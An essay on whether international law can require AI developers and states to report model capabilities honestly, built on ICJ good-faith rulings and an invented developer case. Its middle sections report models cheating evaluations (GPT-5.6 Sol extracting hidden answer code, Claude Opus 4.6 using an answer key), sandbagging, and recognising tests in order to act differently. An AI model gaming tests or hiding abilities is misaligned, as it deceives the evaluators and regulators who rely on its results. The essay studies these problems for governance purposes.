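# Whether International Law Can Require AI Developers to Disclose Capabilities Honestly

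## The question and the international law behind it

International law binds states in their dealings with one another, and it reaches companies mostly through the national laws of the states where they operate. This is awkward for advanced AI because the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (developers) know much more than governments about what those models can do. Regulators rely on what developers tell them, and foreign governments rely on what regulators pass on. A capability report is any statement in that chain about what a model can do, such as test results, a safety document or a notice that something went wrong. Whether international law requires anyone to make these reports honestly depends mostly on which other duties they already have.

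Good faith requires states to create and perform their legal obligations honestly and with regard to the reliance of others. It looks like the most promising principle for requiring honest disclosure, but it governs how a state performs its existing duties and rarely creates new ones. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, held in 1988 that good faith cannot by itself produce an obligation that would not otherwise exist. A duty of honest reporting therefore needs a basis in a treaty, a custom or a national law. If a state has promised to report, good faith requires that its reports not be misleading, even if they arrive on time. A state with no duty to report may be able to mislead a foreign government without breaking any rule of international law.

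Legal scholars took up the wider subject in late 2026. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued that technology executives' warnings about AI show an urgent need for international legal efforts to regulate it. Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Any such scheme relies on truthful reports, because a limit on dangerous capabilities achieves little if the developer can misstate them.

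### Where the rules come from

No world parliament passes international law, so a lawyer has to show where a rule comes from before relying on it. The usual starting point is the list of sources in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the treaty under which the Court works. The list was written in 1920 for the Court's predecessor, and the ICJ (2019) has described treaties, custom and general principles of law as the primary sources on it. Court decisions and scholarly writings rank lower, as "subsidiary means" for working out what the rules are (Emory Libraries, *International Law Basics*). The 1988 ruling on good faith is therefore strong evidence of the law, but not a source of it.

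A treaty is the simplest way to create a reporting duty. It is a written agreement between states, and as a rule it binds only the states that join it. The parties could agree to make their developers report certain test results and to share those results with each other. They would then automatically be bound to carry out these obligations in good faith. Under Article 2(2) of the United Nations Charter, for example, members must "fulfil in good faith the obligations assumed by them". The word "assumed" indicates that the clause applies to obligations a member has already taken on.

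Customary international law is unwritten. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law, sets out a two-part test for it in *Identification of customary international law* (2018). There must be a general practice, and states must accept that practice as law. The second part excludes practices that states follow for other reasons. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet that abstention has not by itself produced a customary ban, because states have not abstained out of a belief that the law required it.

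Under this test, the case for a customary rule on AI is weak, at least for a rule specific to capability reports. Leading developers publish safety documents about their models, but they are companies, and custom is based on what states do. Many of the documents are also voluntary. For a customary duty of honest capability reporting to exist, states would need to exchange such reports regularly and do so because they believe the law requires it.

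According to Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, international law is technology neutral, meaning that its general rules cover new technologies as well as old ones. If customary international law already obliges a state to warn its neighbours of serious dangers arising on its territory, that duty could apply to AI without a separate custom. The remaining questions are what the duty requires and whether an AI model is the kind of danger it covers.

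General principles of law, which include good faith, are the least familiar of the three sources. The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) divides them into principles common to national legal systems, which lawyers may carry over if they are compatible with the international system, and principles that may form within the international system. The Commission adopted this text on 27 April 2026 and finished its commentaries in July, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

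Draft conclusion 10 complicates the answer given above. Under it, general principles can be a basis for substantive rights and obligations, as well as help to interpret other rules. This raises the question of why good faith, as a general principle, can't create a duty to tell the truth about AI.

I think the two positions are compatible, because the Commission was describing what general principles can do as a category, without claiming that every principle does all of it, and the ICJ was ruling specifically on good faith. The Commission also noted that lawyers mainly turn to general principles when other rules leave a matter unresolved. Some states would limit them to that role. The UAE Mission to the UN called general principles supplementary and gap-filling, and observed that the ICJ has very rarely referred to them, mostly on questions of procedure.

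The passage still leaves room to argue, without relying on good faith, that a narrower principle, such as a ban on deceiving a public authority, is common to legal systems everywhere. This would be much harder than invoking good faith by name, because the Commission's method would require a wide and representative comparison of national laws across the regions of the world, and then a showing that the principle suits relations between states.

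### Binding law and voluntary commitments

Most of the promises developers and governments have made each other about AI are not legally binding. The International Law Commission is now working out how to describe such promises. In June, Fife (2026) presented the Commission's provisional definition in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. It covers written agreements between states, international organisations, or both that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. Fife explained that such an agreement may still have legal relevance, for instance as evidence of how the parties to a treaty understand that treaty, and that it can have binding effects under a participant's national law. The participants also remain subject to the rest of international law.

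Several voluntary texts appeared in the autumn of 2026. In September, six companies signed a White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a continuation of self-regulation. In December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten principles for responsible development.

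A French-led declaration of 9 November comes closest to addressing capability reports. Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Canada endorsed it, as did developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories promised more information sharing, "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and failures of control over AI, and work towards a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments in a format that would let readers compare models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that developers committed to providing information about known risks, and that the French communiqué included no implementation timetable or sanctions.

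If a signatory hides a risk it knows about, it breaks its word and may do considerable damage to its reputation, but the declaration itself gives no state a legal claim. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but expected the declaration to fail without regulators to follow up. He may be too pessimistic, but the declaration would not be legally binding even if it succeeded. Its form also matters for customary international law, because states that choose a non-binding form are signalling that they do not yet regard the practice as a legal duty.

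The declaration also fits awkwardly with the Commission's project, because companies signed it alongside states. Fife reported that the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "other entities", which readers might have taken to include private bodies.

### Why the duties fall on states

States make treaties, and their practice creates custom, so the resulting duties normally fall on states. Just Security summarises that treaties, custom and general principles bind states, individuals must not commit international crimes, and corporations have a social responsibility to respect human rights. A social responsibility is much weaker than a legal obligation. Whether a company can ever owe more than that directly under international law is contested, and for most purposes the law applies to companies indirectly, through states.

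International law can reach developers indirectly, through states, in two ways. A state can promise other states that it will regulate its developers and then pass a statute under which they owe a duty to the national regulator. Alternatively, if a developer causes harm abroad, the injured state can complain to the state of origin (the state where the risky activity takes place or that controls it). The injured state might argue that the state of origin supervised the company carelessly or, more rarely, that the company's conduct counts as the state's own.

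Some jurisdictions are already regulating AI developers without a treaty. In *United States*, a November 2026 survey of American rules, Tam described a federal government that has largely favoured voluntary safeguards while several states legislate. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's statute takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A government in Europe or Asia can read whatever California makes developers publish, but it is not the regulator to which they must report.

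The question therefore needs separate answers for what a state owes other states, what a developer owes a regulator, and what a developer could owe a foreign state. The last obligation has the weakest legal basis, although a foreign state may be the one harmed by a false report.

### How capability information travels

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes what developers should report and to whom. Developers would give details of training runs only to governments. They would share test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, independent experts, and other developers that report in return. For cyber risk, that evidence would include signs that a model can discover software vulnerabilities or write malware. If the information also had to reach a foreign government, there would be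 four points at which it could be lost or distorted.

1. **Testing.** The developer usually decides which tests to run and how hard to push the model. Information can disappear here before anyone has written it down. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously in the first place.
2. **Reporting.** The developer can send the regulator something inaccurate or incomplete, by accident or on purpose. It has reasons to: trade secrets, its reputation, legal liability, and the worry that competitors will keep quiet while it confesses.
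3. **Handling by the home regulator.** The regulator may lack the skill to spot a bad report. It may also hold a good one too closely. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose dangerous capabilities to some government bodies and not others, which is sensible for security, but it means that the officials who deal with foreign governments may never see the report.
4. **Passing it to another state.** The home state can shorten the report, delay it, alter it or keep it back. Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed account of what a model can attack is useful to attackers. A government could also use that excuse to protect its own industry.

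The developer controls the information at the first two points, and national law is the natural place to look for a duty there. The home state controls it at the other two, where international law applies more directly. But if a falsehood is introduced early, a government may believe it and give its neighbour a false report in good faith.

### An invented case

The developer, the states and the events in this case are all fictional. Developer D works in State A. Its staff set a new model a simulated network attack, and the model completes the attack in 6 of 10 runs. State A passes whatever D reports to State B, which has no access to the model and relies on the report when it decides how to protect its hospitals. State A knows only what D tells it. The case has three versions:

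- **Version one.** D reports that the model succeeded in 1 run out of 10. This is false.
- **Version two.** D runs a second test and makes it deliberately weak, with too little time and too few tools for the model to show what it can do. The model succeeds in 1 run out of 10. D reports that figure, which is true, and leaves out the first test.
- **Version three.** D says nothing. State A has no report to pass on, and State B keeps the protection it already had.

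Ten runs is a small sample, but the gap between the two figures is large enough to change a decision. Suppose an attacker can use the model five times against a hospital, each attempt is independent, and the test reflects real conditions. At a success rate of 6 in 10, the chance of at least one successful attack is $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%. At 1 in 10, it is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. An official in State B who believes the lower figure might reasonably spend the money on something else.

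D could not plausibly blame bad luck, either. If the model's true success rate on the original test is 6 in 10, ten new runs would produce at most one success only about once in 600 times.

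## What makes a capability report honest

Honest disclosure combines four duties, and a law can impose some of them without the others. The duty not to lie forbids a developer from stating what it knows is false. The duty not to mislead forbids it from selecting true facts that leave a false impression. The duty to correct requires it to update a report that has become untrue, and the duty to volunteer requires it to report information nobody asked for.

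### The four duties in the invented case

The first three versions of the invented case don't cover corrections, so a fourth is needed. In March, Developer D tests its model with the best tools D has. The model succeeds in 1 of 10 runs, and D reports that figure to State A. In June, an engineer builds better tools and the same model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, but D does not correct the March report.

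| What D does | Duty it breaks |
|---|---|
| Version one: sees 6 successes in 10, reports 1 in 10 | Not to lie |
| Version two: runs a weak second test and reports only that | Not to mislead |
| Version three: says nothing | To volunteer, if D has such a duty |
| Version four: lets the March figure stand after June | To correct |

Version two is awkward for lawmakers because every word D wrote is true, so a statute that bans only false statements would not cover it. Companies in other industries have misled the public in similar ways. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

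In version four, D's statement about March is still true, but the conclusion State B drew from it, that the model is bad at attacking networks, has become false. A duty to correct must therefore cover the conclusion people are relying on. If it covered only the literal sentence, a developer could avoid ever having to correct anything by dating every statement.

Developers already correct their safety documents. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and amended it six days later, because it had given "a 1M token limit" for a test that the model took with an unlimited budget. Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes, so a token budget limits how long it can work. The error mattered because a reader who believed in the limit would have expected the model to do better without one. OpenAI also amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after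 six days, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

The duty to volunteer is the most demanding of the four, because someone has to decide what is worth reporting before anyone can be at fault for leaving it out. But under a law without this duty, D can be at fault for what it reports and not for reporting nothing, so version three becomes its safest choice.

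State A believes the figure it passes on in versions one and two, but it is still responsible for its own honesty. If it later learns about the 6 in 10 and doesn't correct the old number it gave State B, that failure is State A's, whatever D did earlier.

### Why capability is not a single fact

All four duties are easier to apply if there is one true figure to report. With AI models there often isn't.

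In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and used the results to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. The difficulty was that Sol cheated, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

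| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is this high because METR had no data on several of the most informative long tasks after it discarded the cheating attempts.

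Transformer noted that, by the usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and behind Claude Mythos. By the most generous rule, it could do nearly seven weeks of human work. Which number matters depends on the reader. A company that wants software written properly should look at the 11.3-hour figure, because a program that cheats its tests is useless to it. A security official might be more interested in the cheating, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is uncomfortably close to doing the same in a hospital's network.

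METR published all three figures, explained the scoring and warned that none was a robust measurement. Using other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it separately judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a good model for an honest report. A developer that gave the regulator only the 11.3-hour figure and its investors only the 270-hour figure would mislead at least one of them, even though it reported both figures accurately.

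GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, had an equally wide spread of scores for a different reason. It was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The scores depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The harness mattered much more than the reasoning effort setting. With reasoning effort at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% through the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

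OpenAI announced the 99.9% without naming the harness in the same sentence. The number then spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had made this comparison without noting that the harnesses differed. With both models on the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra did about eight times as well, not thirteen. An eightfold improvement is still enormous, so the faulty comparison was unnecessary.

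ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Neither score is the "real" one, because they serve different purposes. A regulator ranking models needs the Standard score, but a government deciding how to protect its hospitals should usually ask for the higher of the two, because an attacker will use the better software.

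### Elicitation, sandbagging and test recognition

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, time or extra training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much elicitation can change a score. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low scores, so it turned on two settings that retained earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

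OpenAI had an obvious reason to investigate, because the score made its product look bad. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities makes a product look good and may spare the developer restrictions and delay. Few people at D would worry about why their model is so poor at attacking hospitals. Elicitation is therefore weakest where the developer has least to gain from a high score, unless someone else insists on thorough testing.

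Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. The developer can arrange it, as D does in version two, or the model can do it on its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers have observed models underperforming on evaluations in experiments, but caution that experimental behaviour of this general kind may not carry over to real use.

A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested, and many models now can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model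 did best. But Li and colleagues prompted the models to make this judgement, so the scores don't measure how often a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks.

Evidence from inside the models helps with that. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its output. Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized".

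Whether models act on what they recognise is less clear. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which say they are being tested behave much the same anyway. Both findings could be right if models act on the recognition only in some kinds of test. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that dealt with the problem honestly by declining to give an alignment assessment (a judgement of how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

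Vishwarupe and colleagues put the difficulty into a formula. Let $P_T$ be how often a model does something under test conditions and $P_D$ how often it does the same thing in ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

Suppose D's model succeeds in 10% of test attacks but holds back when it recognises a test, so that the differential is −0.5. Its success rate in real use is then $0.1 - (-0.5) = 0.6$. Running the same test ten thousand times would give D a very precise estimate of the model's success rate in tests, but would not reveal the rate in real use.

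A report that a model *cannot* do something dangerous needs much more support than a report that it can. A model that completes an attack during a test can complete that attack, at least under those conditions, but a model that fails may be unable, badly equipped or unwilling. Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's score. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

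### If the model hid the ability, did the developer lie?

Suppose D tests its model as well as it knows how, the model underperforms on purpose, and D reports 1 success in 10. D is wrong, but it hasn't lied, because nobody at D believes the report is false. Treating the model's concealment as D's own would be strange, because the model deceived D too. Whether D has broken the law depends on the mental state the law requires.

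Under a standard of actual knowledge, D is at fault only if it knew the true figure, or knew that the reported one was unreliable. This matches the ordinary meaning of lying, and it protects developers from punishment for honest mistakes. But it also gives D a reason to avoid finding out. D could keep its testers away from the people who write the reports, or stop testing when the results look reassuring. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". A knowledge standard would encourage AI developers to do the same.

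A developer is reckless if it knows of a serious risk that its report is wrong and sends it anyway. If D's own tools showed that the model recognised a quarter of the test problems, and D reported the low score without mentioning this, D would be reckless even though it never learned the true figure. D can easily avoid this by reporting its doubt along with the score.

The negligence standard goes further and also covers what a reasonably careful developer would have found out. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts don't excuse a defendant merely because everyone else was careless too. In a 1932 case, a tugboat operator was at fault for not having a working radio receiver, though this was common at the time, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, if another week of testing would cost D little compared with the damage to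 a hospital, D can't defend itself by pointing out that its competitors skip it too.

What counts as careful will change as the methods improve. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which usually only the developer has. For a simpler check, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. The blogger was not much reassured, because the check works best if a model's visible reasoning reveals that it is hiding its abilities.

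A report should probably count as dishonest only if the developer was at least reckless about whether it was true. A developer that doesn't care whether its report is true is being dishonest, whereas one that makes a careless mistake is incompetent. Negligence is better suited to a separate duty to test properly. Having both duties also partly answers the worry that requiring disclosure will discourage testing, because a developer gains much less by not testing if that is itself a breach. Kolt and colleagues favor sanctions for both negligent and deliberate misreporting, because they think this would push developers to set up proper reporting processes.

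A company's knowledge is also spread among its staff. The engineer who ran D's first test knows about the 6 successes, but the official who signs the report may have seen only the later figure. If the law considers only what the signatory knew, D can have an honest person sign a misleading report. This would be harder if a named official had to ask the testers for all their results and confirm in writing that they had done so.

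### What an adequate report contains

An outsider cannot judge D's honesty from a bare "1 in 10". McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies about what a report should include. Their standard covers chemical and biological tests, but they expect that it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. It concerns the quality of the reporting and does not guarantee that the test itself was any good. From their criteria and the cases above, a report needs at least the following:

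- The exact model version, and whether it is the one the developer released. An earlier version may be much less capable.
- Which safeguards were on. A model that refuses to attack a network has not shown that it can't. Anthropic, for example, reported one test of Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns both for a "helpful-only" version, which fell well short of the necessary capability, and for the fully trained model, which refused.
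- How hard the testers tried. This means the prompts, tools, time and token limits, any extra training, and the results under other conditions. In version two, this is where D's missing tools would show up.
- Every run, including failed ones, with the reasons for failure and the scoring rule. A crash, a refusal and a genuine inability all look the same in a percentage.
- The uncertainty, with the number of runs.
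- The date of the test and the date of the report, so that readers can tell when new tools may have overtaken the result.

The same information matters when a report compares two models. OpenAI wrote that Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a new test, and that Astra did so in 0%. The sentence states whether production safeguards were in place for Sol but not for Astra. Without that information for both models, a reader can't tell whether the improvement came from the model or from the safeguards.

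Capability reports usually give uncertainty too little attention. With 1 success in 10 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 45%, a hospital that faces five independent attempts has a $1 - 0.55^5$, or roughly 95%, chance of at least one successful attack. An official in State B who saw the interval would know that ten runs cannot establish that the model is safe. But the interval accounts only for chance, so the official could not tell from it that D left out the tools.

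The wording of the conclusion also matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". This is more useful than a percentage because it includes the conditions under which the ability appears. D could similarly have written that the model usually fails with basic tools but usually succeeds with good ones.

### Secrecy

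A report with this much detail could help attackers repeat what the model did, and even the bare result may be risky if it shows criminals which model to try. Developers also have commercial secrets. Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property, competitive advantage and security as legitimate reasons for withholding information, at least about training data, but add that non-disclosure can conceal bad practices.

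This is a strong objection to publishing everything, but it is much weaker against telling a regulator in confidence. Kolt and colleagues would reserve training details for governments. They suggest that an incident report to a wider group could describe the dangerous use without revealing the model's architecture, training methods or data. They also require that the recipient be able to keep the material secure. If State A's regulator stores reports on a badly protected server, D has a valid reason to withhold the attack method until the server is secured.

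D would still have no reason to misstate the result. It can tell State A that the model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and that D is withholding the method. State A then knows what is missing and can ask for it under better protection. An omission is honest when it is disclosed, but version two gives a true figure in place of the missing information and does not disclose that anything was left out. States have a similar argument with each other about what national security allows them to withhold.

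Confidentiality does mean that fewer people can spot a mistake or a lie. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer leaves sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. The statement is useful only if the third party is free to write an unfavorable one. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

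## Whether good faith creates a duty to tell the truth

Good faith governs how states perform their obligations, so it can turn a duty to report into a duty to report honestly, but the duty to report must come from another source. Kolb (2006) interpreted good faith more broadly in *Principles as Sources of International Law (with Special Reference to Good Faith)*, arguing that it also protects the expectations one state raises in another and can create obligations to which no state formally agreed.

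### The texts

Good faith appears in the UN Charter, in the General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, and in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which contains the rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. Article 49 of the Convention is also relevant because it deals with fraud, though it doesn't use the phrase "good faith".

| Text | What it provides | What must already exist |
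|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 2(2) | Members fulfil their Charter obligations in good faith | A Charter obligation |
| Friendly Relations Declaration | States fulfil in good faith their obligations under the Charter, general international law and valid treaties | An obligation from one of these sources |
| Vienna Convention, Article 18 | A state that has signed a treaty does not defeat its object and purpose before it takes effect | A signature or other consent |
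| Vienna Convention, Article 26 | The parties perform a treaty in good faith | A treaty in force |
| Vienna Convention, Article 31 | States and courts interpret a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in light of its purpose | A treaty to interpret |
| Vienna Convention, Article 49 | A state that joined a treaty because of another negotiating state's fraud may treat its own consent as invalid | A treaty that resulted from the fraud |

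The 1970 declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, though lawyers commonly cite it to explain what the Charter's principles mean. It is broader than Article 2(2) because it also covers obligations under custom and other treaties, but it still concerns how states perform their obligations. None of the six texts prohibits a state from lying to another when no other obligation applies between them.

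When states do have an agreement, the texts can require quite a lot. Suppose State A and State B agree to exchange "the results of dangerous-capability tests", and State A sends only the latest result for each model. This would hide the fact that Developer D's model succeeded 6 times out of 10 in its first test. State A might cite a dictionary definition to support its reading, but Article 31 also requires attention to the treaty's purpose, which is to let State B prepare. Article 18 could apply even before the treaty took effect. If State A signed the agreement and then destroyed its old test records during that period, it would defeat much of the purpose of signing.

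Article 49 is the only one of these provisions aimed at lying. Suppose State A's negotiators show State B the 1 in 10 figure while knowing about the 6 in 10 figure, and State B therefore accepts weak limits on network-attack models. State B could invoke the fraud to escape the treaty, but it would then lose even the weak limits. If it had walked away from the talks instead, Article 49 would not help, because there would be no treaty to escape. Article 49 also requires fraud by another negotiating state. If D had fooled both governments, State B would have to rely on another provision, perhaps Article 48, which covers mistakes about a fact essential to a state's consent.

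### The argument for a duty

An advocate for State B might argue for a general duty of honest reporting in four steps:

1. Good faith binds every state.
2. Good faith forbids a state to deceive another state that relies on its word.
3. States rely on capability reports.
4. A state that issues a false capability report therefore breaks international law.

It is hard to dispute that good faith binds every state. The International Court of Justice (1998) called it a well-established principle and traced it through the Charter, the Vienna Convention and its own judgments back to a fisheries arbitration of 1910. But that principle concerns how states create and perform legal obligations. The argument depends on a principle about deceit in general, which its second step merely assumes.

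States also rely on capability reports, at least in the ordinary sense, as State B does when it plans its hospital defences. But the law protects reliance only where it is reasonable, which depends on what the report claimed. If State A writes that it is forwarding D's figure unchecked, State B can expect little more than that State A copied the number correctly. If the report gives a confidence interval of 0.3% to 45%, State B can't reasonably rely on the figure being exactly 10%.

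The conclusion is too broad even if every premise is true. Good faith concerns deceit, and a report can be false without anyone in State A's government knowing, as in versions one and two of the invented case. The argument would therefore apply only to reports that State A knew were false, or perhaps also to those it sent without caring whether they were true. How State B could prove what State A knew is a separate problem.

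The remaining claim is that good faith forbids deceit. Three ICJ rulings are relevant to it, but none depended on whether a statement of fact was false, which is partly why the claim is still open to dispute.

### A promise to stop nuclear tests

Between 1966 and 1972 France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia sued in 1973 to end the tests. France refused to take part and carried out two more series of tests after the Court ordered it to avoid causing fallout on Australian territory while the case was pending.

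In 1974, French officials began to announce that the atmospheric tests were ending. In June the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand, which had brought a parallel case, that the coming tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last of their type. In July the French President said at a press conference that he had made it clear this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and he confirmed that he had left out the earlier qualification when someone remarked on it.

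Australia's Attorney-General argued that France had announced a move to underground testing but had not promised never to test in the atmosphere again. The International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed and held that France's statements, taken together, were legally binding. The Court then saw no need to decide whether the tests had been lawful, since Australia already had what it had asked for.

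The Court reasoned that a state can bind itself by a public statement, oral or written, if it intends to be bound. Other states need not accept the statement, reply to it or give anything in return. The Court held that good faith makes unilateral declarations (public statements by which a state binds itself without a treaty) binding, just as it does treaties. Other states may therefore trust such declarations and insist that the state honour them. The Court added that France had to expect other governments to hear its announcements and act on them.

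This passage is the best ICJ material for State B's advocate because it treats trust between states as a legal matter and doesn't require a treaty. But it has two limits. France's obligation came from what the Court interpreted as its intention to be bound, not merely from Australia's reliance. The Court also warned that not every unilateral act creates an obligation, and that statements limiting a state's freedom should be read restrictively.

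The more serious limit is that France made a promise about its future conduct, whereas a capability report describes what a model can do. Although the International Court of Justice spoke of declarations "concerning legal or factual situations", as State B's advocate would point out, the resulting obligation is to behave consistently with the declaration. It is unclear what this would mean for a sentence such as "the model succeeded in 1 of 10 runs", which is true or false but isn't something State A can keep or break, as France could its promise.

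The result would be different if State A's president announced, intending to be bound, that State A would send State B every result it received from its developers. Each later report would then fulfil an obligation, so State A would have to make it honestly. State B can thus acquire a right to honest reports without negotiating a treaty, if it can persuade an official with sufficient authority to make such a promise publicly. The Court gave most weight to the President's words, and treated ministers' statements as those of the state when they acted under his authority. A technical bulletin from State A's regulator would be a much less certain basis for such a right.

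The French-led AI declaration of November 2026 would probably fail this test, because its non-binding form is good evidence that the signatories did not intend to be legally bound.

### Where good faith was not enough

In *Case Concerning Border and Transborder Armed Actions* (1988), Nicaragua sued Honduras at the International Court of Justice. Honduras argued that Nicaragua could not go to court until the Contadora process, a regional effort to negotiate peace in Central America, was over. Honduras relied partly on a treaty about settling disputes and partly on "elementary considerations of good faith". It said Nicaragua had committed itself to the process through a series of acts ending in a declaration of May 1986.

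The Court gave the famous answer that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". It then found that the initial procedure had ended in June or July 1986, so Nicaragua was free to sue whether or not it had ever made a commitment. Honduras would therefore have lost this point even if the Court had taken a broader view of good faith.

The sentence mattered more ten years later, in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Land and Maritime Boundary Between Cameroon and Nigeria* (1998). Cameroon wanted the Court to decide who had sovereignty over the Bakassi Peninsula and islands in Lake Chad. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and states may accept it in advance by depositing a declaration with the UN Secretary-General. Nigeria had done so in 1965. Cameroon did so on 3 March 1994 and sued on 29 March.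 The Secretary-General took eleven and a half months to send out copies of Cameroon's declaration.

Cameroon kept up bilateral contacts with Nigeria about their boundary without saying that it intended to accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, that it had accepted it, or that it was about to sue. Nigeria argued that this was bad faith. The Court repeated its 1988 statement that good faith does not itself create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. It found no specific duty to inform other states of such plans, so Cameroon's silence infringed no right of Nigeria's, and Nigeria could not rely on good faith alone.

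The Court also explained that Nigeria could have protected itself against surprise lawsuits by adding a condition to its declaration, as the United Kingdom had done in 1958 and about ten other states had done since. This is discouraging for State B, because the Court's reasoning suggests that it should have bargained for any test results it wanted from State A.

The facts made the case easier, because Nigeria was not really unaware of Cameroon's plans. On 4 March it told the UN Security Council that it was surprised by Cameroon's decision to bring proceedings before the Court, and on the same day a UN journal that goes to every permanent mission reported Cameroon's declaration. The Court mentioned this as a comment on the facts, separate from its legal reasoning, but these facts meant that it did not have to decide what good faith requires when one state's silence leaves another ignorant.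 The case would also have been harder if Cameroon had lied and told Nigeria that it had no plans to sue.

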